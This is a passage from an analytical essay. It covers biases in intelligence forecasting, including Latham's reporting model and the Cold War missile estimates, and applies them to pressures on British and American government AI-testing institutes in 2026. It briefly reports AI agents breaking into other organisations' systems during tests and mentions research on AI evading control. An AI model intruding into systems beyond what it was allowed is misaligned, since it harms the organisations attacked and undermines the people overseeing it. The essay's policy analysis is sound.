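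Suppose a group of analysts would, without any such lean, put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and the chance that deterrence will hold at 70 per cent, and that the lean adds 5 points to whichever statement they are asked about. They will say 35 per cent when asked whether the enemy will attack, but 75 per cent when asked whether he is deterred, which leaves only 25 per cent for an attack. A client who mobilises at 30 per cent would do so after the first answer but not after the second, although the evidence is the same.

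In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence was in effect answering the reassuring question when it kept reporting that Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. Much of the Israeli debate before October 2023 was also about whether Hamas was deterred. A tendency to agree would have favoured the wrong answer both times. But a lean of 5 points is far too small to explain why Zeira thought war extremely unlikely in 1973. Overconfidence and his faith in the Concept each explain more of his error.

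There are also reasons to think the lean produces alarm more often than reassurance. Governments set up security agencies to look for dangers, so the agencies probably hear "Is this a threat?" more often than "Is this safe?" An attack may also be easier to picture than a continuing peace, in which case asking about attack might raise estimates by more than asking about deterrence. In Friedman's example about Boko Haram and ISIS, both forms describe something that happened, so the example cannot show whether people would just as readily accept a statement that nothing will happen. A survey could test this by asking half its participants whether a country will attack and the other half whether it will refrain.

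It is also unclear how much of either fault remains in an agency's finished work. Friedman's participants answered quickly, often outside their own field, with no colleague to check them. The underconfident Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, and managers reviewed their forecasts. Review does not guarantee caution, however, because the American estimates of 1957–58 also went through a formal process. Training may help. After Friedman showed some officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, they gave more cautious and accurate answers than officials who had not seen it.

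### What nobody has been able to count

Many of the most important judgements are still secret, and historians can't score them until governments release them. A 1972 West German study of India's nuclear programme, for example, remains closed. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their own accuracy, for fear of exposing analysts to too much criticism. An agency that lets researchers score its forecasts may well be better than average, so the Canadian result may not be typical.

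No dataset can reliably identify warnings that prevented the event they predicted. In the late 1950s American analysts expected West Germany to seek nuclear weapons. Miller scores such predictions as errors, but his appendix lists American opposition among the things that held West Germany back. If the predictions encouraged Washington to press its ally harder, some of these apparent false alarms may have helped prevent what they predicted.

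Other judgements depend on a condition that never arises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American assessment from autumn 2022, which put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops that November, so nobody can say whether the figure was too high or too low.

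Surprise attacks are also too rare to show how accurate an agency's forecasts are. The Carnegie Endowment makes this point about the use of nuclear weapons, where forecasters have only a handful of crises to learn from. Surprise attacks are more common than that, but any one agency faces few of them. If an agency gave a 10 per cent chance of attack in each of 20 separate crises, and two of them ended in an attack, its forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. Exactly two attacks would occur in 29 per cent of such sets of 20 crises if the true chance was 10 per cent each time, but also in 19 per cent of them if it was 5 per cent, and in 14 per cent if it was 20 per cent. Even with 20 crises, a critic could not tell whether the agency's estimate was double the true risk, half of it or correct.

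## What pushes an agency towards alarm or towards reassurance?

American intelligence overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force in the late 1950s and underestimated its growth in the mid-1960s. A constant bias towards alarm or reassurance cannot explain both errors. Analysts may instead lean towards what the officials they serve already believe, fear being blamed for a missed threat more than for a false alarm, or overcorrect for their agency's last failure.

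### Telling the president what he already believes

An agency can slant its reports even if nobody asks it to. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* sets out a mathematical model in which the president wants the truth and still receives distorted reports.

In the model, the Soviet threat is either high or low. An excellent director of intelligence always learns which it is and reports it. An ordinary director gets a signal that is right more often than not, and he may misreport it. The president can't tell which kind of director he has, but he prefers to keep an excellent one. The director wants to keep his post.

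Suppose the president thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the threat is high, an ordinary director's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and half of all directors are excellent. With these invented numbers, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The president expects an excellent director to report a high threat 80 per cent of the time. He expects an honest ordinary director to do so only 62 per cent of the time, which is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3).
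2. A report of a high threat is therefore evidence that the director is excellent. It raises the president's estimate of that chance from 50 to 56 per cent, while a report of a low threat cuts it to 34 per cent.
3. An ordinary director whose signal is "low" can protect his reputation by reporting "high".
4. The president knows about this temptation. The more often ordinary directors exaggerate, the less a report of a high threat does for their reputation. If the truth never came out, the advantage would disappear once they misreported about 47 per cent of their "low" signals, so they would go no further.
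5. The truth may come out, for example through a defector, and a wrong report then exposes the director as ordinary. If his chance of keeping his post rises in step with his reputation, honesty becomes the better policy once the chance of exposure is just under one half.

If the president thinks the threat is probably low, the same reasoning leads the director to reassure him. The model therefore predicts higher estimates under more hawkish presidents, but a weaker effect when the truth is likely to come out soon.

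To test this, Latham collected 317 estimates of Soviet heavy bombers, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles from top-secret American reports. Some estimates were for the current year and others were forecasts. He compared them with figures that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* compiled after the Cold War. He also scored how hawkish each president was, once from his positions on votes in Congress and once from the words in defence speeches he gave before receiving intelligence briefings.

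US estimates of current Soviet ICBM numbers were too high under Eisenhower and too low under Johnson. They were too high again after the first years of Nixon's presidency, and mostly remained too high until the end of the Cold War. Across all the estimates, a president one standard deviation more hawkish received figures about 60 weapons higher, relative to the true number, for each type of weapon. That would have been a large error in 1964, when the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBM launchers, but a small one in 1975, when it had 1,601.

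Ideology also affected forecasts two and a half to four times as much as current counts, depending on the score used. This fits the prediction about exposure, because a forecast for five years ahead is hard to check while the president is still in office. The statistical support is modest, however.

### Seven presidents are too few

Latham tests several rival explanations. Presidents might have ordered alarming figures to win over Congress, but only the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council had access to these reports. Hawkish presidents might have appointed hawkish directors, but the effect persists when he looks only at the years before 1977, when such appointments were largely apolitical. International tension might have produced both hawkish presidents and high estimates. When Latham allows for tension, as measured by the *Bulletin*'s "Doomsday Clock",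 the effect shrinks by about a third.

A more serious problem is that the 317 estimates come from only seven presidencies. When Latham averages the errors for each president, the effect falls by about half and could easily be due to chance. Eisenhower also doesn't fit the pattern well. He received the largest overestimates, yet the score based on speeches ranks him as the third most dovish of the seven, and he publicly played down the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Latham argues that his years were unusual because fear of the Soviet Union was at its height and American surveillance was primitive. If so, something other than the president's beliefs caused the largest error in the data.

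The later overestimates are also in some doubt. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the American estimates, Garthoff says that counts of current Soviet forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s, and that the exaggerations were in forecasts. This conflicts with Latham's finding that ICBM counts were far too high in the 1970s. The conflict may arise because American analysts counted as ICBMs about 310 Soviet missiles that could reach the United States but were meant for targets in Europe and Asia. If the *Bulletin*'s figures left these out, a correct count would look like an exaggeration.

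Individual episodes are better evidence of the client's influence. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to reconsider a judgement that a new Soviet missile did not carry several separately aimed warheads. The judgement contradicted a public statement by the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. Helms had the wording revised but kept the finding. A few months later an aide to Laird objected to a passage saying that the Soviet Union could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted it, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent.

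During the Vietnam War, the pressure was towards reassurance. American strategy depended on killing enemy fighters faster than they could be replaced, and military intelligence persistently underestimated the number of guerrillas. A CIA analyst, Sam Adams, found captured documents suggesting that the estimate for one province was too low by a factor of ten. Senior officials put his memo on "indefinite hold". When George Carver finally gave President Johnson the higher figures in March 1968, he thought he had ended his career, but Johnson thanked him. Four days later, Johnson announced that he was halting much of the bombing and would not run again.

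The Vietnam episode fits Latham's model but shows a weakness in his test, because a hawk does not always expect a large threat. A president who is fighting a war may want to hear that the enemy is weak. The test should therefore depend on what the client believes about the particular danger.

Some estimates also went against the client's beliefs. From 1976 American intelligence put the growth of Soviet defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts worked out that it had been about 2 per cent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. They told Congress this in 1983, although President Reagan was campaigning for higher defence spending and the finding was what Garthoff called a "political embarrassment".

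### Blame, budgets and insurance

An agency may have reason to exaggerate threats regardless of what its client believes. According to Garthoff, American estimators sometimes leaned towards the most plausible bad case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance.

Missed warnings have also often done more damage to officials' careers than exaggerated threats, which pushes agencies towards alarm. Admiral Kimmel and General Short lost their commands within ten days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and General Zeira lost his post after the Agranat Commission reported on the 1973 war. Allen Dulles ran the CIA while it greatly overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, but he lost his job over the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. George Tenet is a partial exception, because he stayed in office for almost three years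 after the attacks of 2001 and resigned in 2004, when the estimate of Iraq's weapons was under heavy criticism.

The bomber and missile "gaps" are the best examples of insurance. Between 1955 and 1957 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. In December 1957 analysts forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, when the country in fact had four.

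Analysts had little information with which to correct these forecasts. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA study of the missile gap, attributes belief in the gap to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and real Soviet success in testing missiles. Satellite photographs dispelled that belief in 1961 by showing that the Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their clumsy first ICBMs and were waiting for a better model.

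Budgets help to explain why the American agencies disagreed. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence expected up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower, more accurate figures, and the CIA's fell in between. The agencies served the same president, had lived through the same failures and generally shared their information. But the Air Force operated the American bombers and long-range missiles that a large Soviet force would justify, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Budget concerns can therefore push one agency towards alarm and another towards reassurance.

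The insurance argument cannot explain several large underestimates from the same period:

- Soviet military manpower rose to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, during the Korean War, but American estimates never exceeded 4.5 million.
- Analysts expected the Soviet force of medium-range jet bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 it was more than twice that size.
- In 1960 they expected 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 709.

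From 1963 to 1968, American analysts also forecast far too few Soviet ICBMs. Even the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a high figure, expected only 600 to 900 by 1970, when there were 1,371. Because ICBMs could reach the United States, this weakens a possible defence of the argument, which is that analysts insured only against attacks on the United States itself, while most of the other forces they underestimated threatened Europe and Asia.

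Garthoff has a better explanation for the errors about bombers and shorter-range missiles. American analysts thought mainly about intercontinental war and assumed that Soviet planners did too. This mistaken assumption led them both to underrate Soviet interest in striking nearby bases and to overrate Soviet interest in refuelling bombers for the flight to America. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, but it acquired about 70.

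Fear of missing a serious threat is a reason to lower the threshold for raising an alarm, but not to raise the estimate itself. If an analyst hides a safety margin in his figures, the client may unknowingly add a second one. Suppose the best estimate is 200 missiles, but the analyst adds 50% and reports 300. A military planner who takes 300 as the best estimate and adds his own 50% margin will prepare for 450.

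Overestimating a threat can also do significant harm. Garthoff complains that estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed, when they partly depended on what the United States did. An exaggerated estimate could lead to an American build-up, and the Soviet Union might respond by building the weapons that the estimate had wrongly predicted.

### After 1949, a swing in some estimates

If agencies overcorrect, they should exaggerate threats after missing one and lean towards reassurance after a false alarm. An early case to check this against is the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which came four years before the date the CIA had judged most probable.

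US intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet nuclear stockpile after failing to foresee how soon the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, although the Soviet Union had no ready stockpile that year. By November the agencies were forecasting that it would have 245 by mid-1954. They also warned that it might start a general war. Some of this alarm probably came from the Korean War, which began in June 1950, rather than from embarrassment over the test.

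The missile gap fits this pattern much less well. Between October 1954 and March 1957, analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. If the surprise of 1949 had made them generally alarmist, these dates should have been too early. Analysts changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959 only after the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Garthoff calls the reaction "somewhat panicked", but they were reacting to a new Soviet success rather than to their mistake in 1949. The same shock may have contributed to the false alarms that Miller counted in the proliferation forecasts of 1957–58.

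### From the low forecasts of the 1960s to Team B

The missile gap was followed by forecasts that erred the other way, as this selection of Garthoff's figures shows.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1964 | Up to 400 | About 200 |
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
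| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The timing fits the idea of a swing, but there is no direct evidence that embarrassment over the missile gap caused the low forecasts. Garthoff traces them to an assumption that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. He finds that assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted deterrence and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The president's beliefs only partly explain the low forecasts. Johnson was dovish on both of Latham's scores, but the low forecasts began in October 1963 under Kennedy, who was the third most hawkish of the seven presidents on the score based on speeches.

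The next swing is better documented. Garthoff says the low forecasts increased alarm when the Soviet force grew, and led analysts to reconsider what Moscow wanted. Analysts tended to underrate the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s, then overrated it from 1977 to 1980, which made American missile silos look vulnerable to a surprise attack. Garthoff thinks they may have overrated it partly because they were overcompensating, but also because Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 had gone better than expected.

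Outside the agencies, members of the president's foreign intelligence advisory board already thought the official estimates too complacent. They proposed that a group of outsiders more sceptical of Soviet aims examine the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976 to the group, which became known as Team B.

Team B reported that the Soviet Union was preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable" and might expect to gain military superiority within ten years. It forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It also expected the Soviet Union to deploy a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never did. Team B saw no economic limit on Soviet forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and would keep it slow for nine years.

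Team B also treated a lack of evidence as a cause for concern rather than reassurance when American intelligence found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. If a rival is good at hiding things, finding no sign of a programme may be only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, but it is not evidence that it does.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on his paper, accepts that some of Team B's forecasts were wrong but thinks the team usefully forced analysts to consider that Soviet leaders might see nuclear weapons differently from Americans. Richard Betts regrets that the exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two sides. Rosen and Betts have a point about the value of dissent, but a team whose members all leaned the same way was poorly suited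 to finding out which way the official estimates were wrong.

Team B is also weak evidence that agencies overcorrect. Its members were outsiders chosen for their hard-line views, and Garthoff says they had little direct effect on the official estimates. The agencies' own overestimates are more relevant. Every year from 1974 to 1986, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to modernise its long-range forces faster than it did.

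### Iraq in 2002 and Sadat's visit in 1977

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence failed to detect much of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered it after the war and dismantled it during the 1990s. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. There is evidence that the earlier miss affected later judgements. Britain's 2004 Butler Review concluded that overreaction to previous errors had influenced some assessments of Iraq's weapons.

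Analysts had learned in 1991 that Iraq could hide a large programme, so they were right to treat the failure to find one in 2002 as weaker evidence of its absence than it would otherwise have been. Their mistake was to give that failure almost no weight.

It is hard to say how much the swing contributed, because the other pressures also pushed towards alarm. The attacks of 2001 had made another miss seem intolerable, and President George W. Bush's administration already believed that Iraq had the weapons. Latham cites an official commission's finding that the reports for the president alone were more alarmist than the published ones. This suggests that analysts were not exaggerating only to persuade the public, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to please the president or sincerely agreed with him.

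In Israel, a false alarm was explicitly linked to an earlier missed warning. In November 1977, shortly before President Sadat of Egypt came to Jerusalem, the army's chief of staff, General Mordechai Gur, warned in a newspaper interview that the visit might be a deception like that of 1973. Israel and Egypt signed a peace treaty 16 months later. Gur's suspicion had some basis, since Sadat had deceived Israel four years earlier. It was also unwelcome to the prime minister, Menachem Begin, who had invited Sadat.

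### Failures that no swing followed

These pairs of errors are famous partly because they make a neat story. Even if an agency's past errors had no effect on its later ones, and each error was equally likely to overstate or understate the threat, about half would still be the opposite of the one before. A fair test of whether agencies swing from one error to the other must therefore include failures after which an agency erred in the same direction again.

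There are many cases in which one surprise did not prevent another. Americans set up a central intelligence office partly because of Pearl Harbor, but it was late in predicting the Soviet bomb. India's nuclear test of May 1974 surprised American intelligence, and analysts then overestimated India's interest in weapons, as we would expect if agencies move towards alarm after missing a threat. But India's tests in May 1998 surprised them again. Israel still remembered the surprise attack of 1973 when it was surprised again in 2023.

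The missile forecasts are better evidence because Garthoff reports a whole series, not just the worst cases. They were too high from late 1957 until 1962 and too low from 1963 until 1968. From 1964 onwards, analysts saw the Soviet force grow every year and usually raised their forecasts, but not by enough. This looks more like a strong belief changing slowly despite contrary evidence than like repeated overcorrection.

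Agencies can identify an error and still fail to correct it. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the national estimates consistently exaggerated the growth of Soviet forces. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable, but building all the weapons forecast would have required an unlikely increase in spending. The analysts could not tell which weapons to cut from the forecast. By 1986 they had a statistical method for reducing the total, and the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed explaining the problem in a footnote. The agencies did not accept the footnote, and the overestimates continued.

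An agency can also learn from a mistake without overcorrecting. Miller found that American forecasts of proliferation improved after the false alarms of 1957–58 and showed little bias towards either alarm or reassurance.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, warn that training against a bias nobody has measured may produce the opposite bias. Analysts who hear only that overconfidence is dangerous may make every forecast more cautious. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were already underconfident, so such training would probably have made their forecasts worse. The warning also applies to an agency that tells its staff never to miss another attack. Without a record, the agency cannot know whether its past forecasts were too reassuring in general or only wrong about one event.

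### How many cases each explanation fits

The table applies the explanations to eight errors. "Partly" means that an explanation fits some of the people, years or evidence involved. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Error | Client's belief | Blame and insurance | Swing after the last failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb expected too late, 1949 | Unclear | No | No |
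| Bomber and missile gaps, 1955–61 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Too few ICBMs forecast, 1963–68 | Partly | No | Yes |
| Soviet accuracy and modernisation overrated, 1974–86 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Egyptian and Syrian attack discounted, 1973 | No | No | Partly |
| Sadat's visit suspected, 1977 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq's weapons overestimated, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hamas attack discounted, 2023 | Partly | No | Partly |

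By this count, the swing ranks first, with four full fits and three partial ones. Blame and insurance rank second, with four full fits, and the client's belief ranks last, with one full fit and three partial ones.

The swing from one error to the opposite one leads the other explanations by less than the table suggests. Half of the cases are in the table because people cite them as swings, and a critic can nearly always find an earlier error in the opposite direction. October 1973, for example, fits the pattern only because that spring's alert ended quietly, which strengthened Zeira, the Israeli military intelligence chief who had opposed it.

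The explanation based on blame and insurance fits all four overestimates and none of the four underestimates. Fear of blame is therefore a plausible cause of exaggeration, but it cannot be strong enough to prevent misses. The explanation based on the client's belief fits the fewest episodes but has the most direct evidence in individual ones, such as Helms's deleted passage and the memo on Vietnam.

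None of the explanations clearly fits the estimate of when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb. The analysts had Pearl Harbor to remind them of the danger of surprise. Their poor information about Soviet uranium better explains the error.

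## Which of these pressures act on government AI institutes?

AI institutes serve ministers, need money and risk blame when something goes wrong, so the pressures that distort intelligence agencies' judgement could distort theirs too. By late 2026 those pressures gave the UK AI Security Institute more reason to exaggerate dangers, and its American counterpart more reason to play down the dangers of American models. Both institutes could test the models they were judging, which gave them an advantage over the analysts of Soviet missiles, who could not test the missiles.

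### The two institutes in late 2026

The AI Security Institute says its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs officials in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research. It studies how much AI helps with cyber attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether AI systems could evade attempts to control them.

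The Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, describes the American institute's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The institute was called CAISI until autumn 2026. It is the industry's main government contact for testing and evaluates models under voluntary agreements. It focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

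The word "demonstrable" in effect raises the centre's alarm threshold. Nobody can yet demonstrate that a future system will escape human control, so the centre has little reason to warn of that danger, however grave it might be. The British institute, by contrast, has a research programme on loss of control.

Neither institute is a regulator. The table's details about Britain come mainly from the British institute itself and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Those about the United States come mainly from the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

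| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent body** | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| **Leadership** | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | No permanent head; the head of NIST is acting director |
| **Budget** | £66 million a year, and a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
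| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | A very small staff, with recent departures |
| **Access to models** | Before release, by arrangement with companies | Before release, under voluntary agreements |
| **Publication** | Research and test results | Guidance on methods; model assessments halted in June 2026 |

The American centre has lost much of its freedom to publish. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reports that in June officials including Sean Cairncross,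 the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order.

The Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what its users could do without it. Its website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt may not have covered foreign models.

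The British institute publishes more, but it too is close to the government it serves. In September the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That month Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested.

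### What London wants to hear

An official who wants to keep his post has reason to report what his client already believes, as Latham's model predicts. In Britain, the client's beliefs about AI have become more pessimistic.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. He said in a statement to the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counted as bias. In a letter about the institute, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

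The same government was courting the industry. In the press release from DSIT, Kyle's department, announcing the institute's new name, the head of Anthropic looked forward to exploring how its model Claude could improve British public services. An institute serving that government had reason to find enough danger in AI to justify its own work, but not so much that the government would be discouraged from adopting it.

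By autumn 2026 ministers were more worried. AI agents tested by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government took warnings from inside the industry "extremely seriously". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself without human direction.

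Burnham relied on a letter from the institute's directors. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter.

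Once a prime minister has cited an institute's warnings to the world, the institute will find it awkward to report that the danger has receded. But their agreement does not prove that the institute defers to Burnham, since it may have persuaded him. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain", and Burnham said he did not wish to be alarmist. The institute would show its independence more clearly by reporting something unwelcome to him, for example that a safeguard worked well enough to make one of his proposed rules unnecessary.

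### What Washington wants to hear

When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the body's main role stayed more or less the same. But its staff learned that their client associated warnings about AI with censorship.

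The White House has since paid more attention to the risks, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyber attacks. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pushed to give security more weight when models are evaluated, and the executive order of June 2026 was a victory for them. In September Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to monitor their models, commission outside assessments and set up board committees to deal with the findings, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk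 is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The president's own language remains optimistic. His order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" contained the phrase "limitless opportunities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

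The American centre therefore has clients who want different things. Security officials may welcome evidence that a model is dangerous, while advisers who worry about delay may not. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. If they are right, whether the staff face pressure to exaggerate or play down a model's dangers depends heavily on who receives those reports.

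The direction of the centre's errors probably also depends on where a model comes from. Its duties include finding hidden flaws in adversaries' systems and defending American technology against foreign rules. A harsh report on a Chinese model serves both purposes, but one on an American model could help a foreign regulator. US Air Force intelligence had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles. If the centre exaggerated the dangers of Chinese models and understated those of American ones, the errors could cancel out and leave its average error near zero.

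### Access on other people's terms

An AI institute usually needs a company's permission to test a model before release, whereas American intelligence could photograph Soviet missile sites without Moscow's permission. A company that dislikes the results can be slower to share its next model, which pushes both institutes towards reassuring conclusions.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute said in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. In October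 Narayan said that ministers had been working with the US government and the companies to keep access, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

If the Politico report is accurate, the institute also depends on the goodwill of a foreign government. It might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed an American company if it expected Washington to respond by restricting access.

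Companies have some reason to want a strict tester, because a favourable verdict from a government body helps them more if the public believes the body would have reported a problem. In June 2026, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, just as the White House was restricting it. A company may also welcome a finding that its model is very good at hacking, because the same skill helps sell the model to people who defend networks. An institute that depends on companies for access is therefore more likely to soften its findings about safeguards and misbehaviour than its findings about ability.

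Other ties are less direct. Several leaders of the British institute came from the companies it tests. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They may be sympathetic to former colleagues, but they may also have joined the institute because their old work alarmed them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the credits give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

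### Money and blame

Britain's institute gains when AI looks dangerous. The further £120 million is nearly twice its annual budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to the summer's incidents and to growing concern about cyber attacks. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

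These events were real, so the grant doesn't show that the institute profited from exaggeration. The Treasury also argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure could withstand the threats. The institute can therefore also justify its budget by helping businesses use AI safely, which weakens its incentive to frighten people.

In Washington, growing concern had not brought the centre more money by November 2026, and it still received about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. The Associated Press reports that some people argue moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. If they are right, its budget depends on pleasing the White House, which gives it a financial reason to agree with what the White House believes.

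Fear of blame pushed intelligence agencies towards alarm, but no head of an AI institute is known to have lost the job for missing a danger. In the most prominent dismissal, in April 2026, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge of CAISI. Some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor could reasonably conclude that offending the White House was a greater threat to his job than overlooking a risk.

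After the incidents of summer 2026, Parliament and the press directed most of their questions at companies and ministers, but *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists the British institute among the organisations that reported incidents. An institute that runs powerful agents in its tests can cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent, and it would then have a motive to describe it as minor. Intelligence agencies seldom face this conflict when they estimate the size of a foreign army.

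False alarms also carry a different risk for AI institutes, which can expect a powerful company to dispute each one. When the CIA counted too many Soviet missiles, the Soviet government was in no position to complain to the White House. A company knows what it has lost when a mistaken warning delays its release, and its executives have access to the president.

### Who expects exaggeration, and who expects silence

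Lutnick's complaint about "the guise of national security" comes closest to an accusation that the American institute exaggerated. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any body could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. His argument is mainly about the harm from false alarms, so it supports a high threshold for raising an alarm but does not show that an institute would exaggerate.

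Critics of the new arrangements in Washington expect the opposite error, telling the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that treating model safety as a national security issue invites secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what government testing was for if companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators.

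Officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, but there is no comparable evidence that they have altered a finding. The client may therefore still receive an accurate warning in private, but that is less help to a hospital or bank that needs to know whether a model is dangerous.

AI Now objected to the British institute's change of name for a different reason. It saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of advanced AI, which carry security risks of their own. On this view, an institute could exaggerate the threat of criminals using AI while underestimating the risks of military use.

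### Testing the model itself

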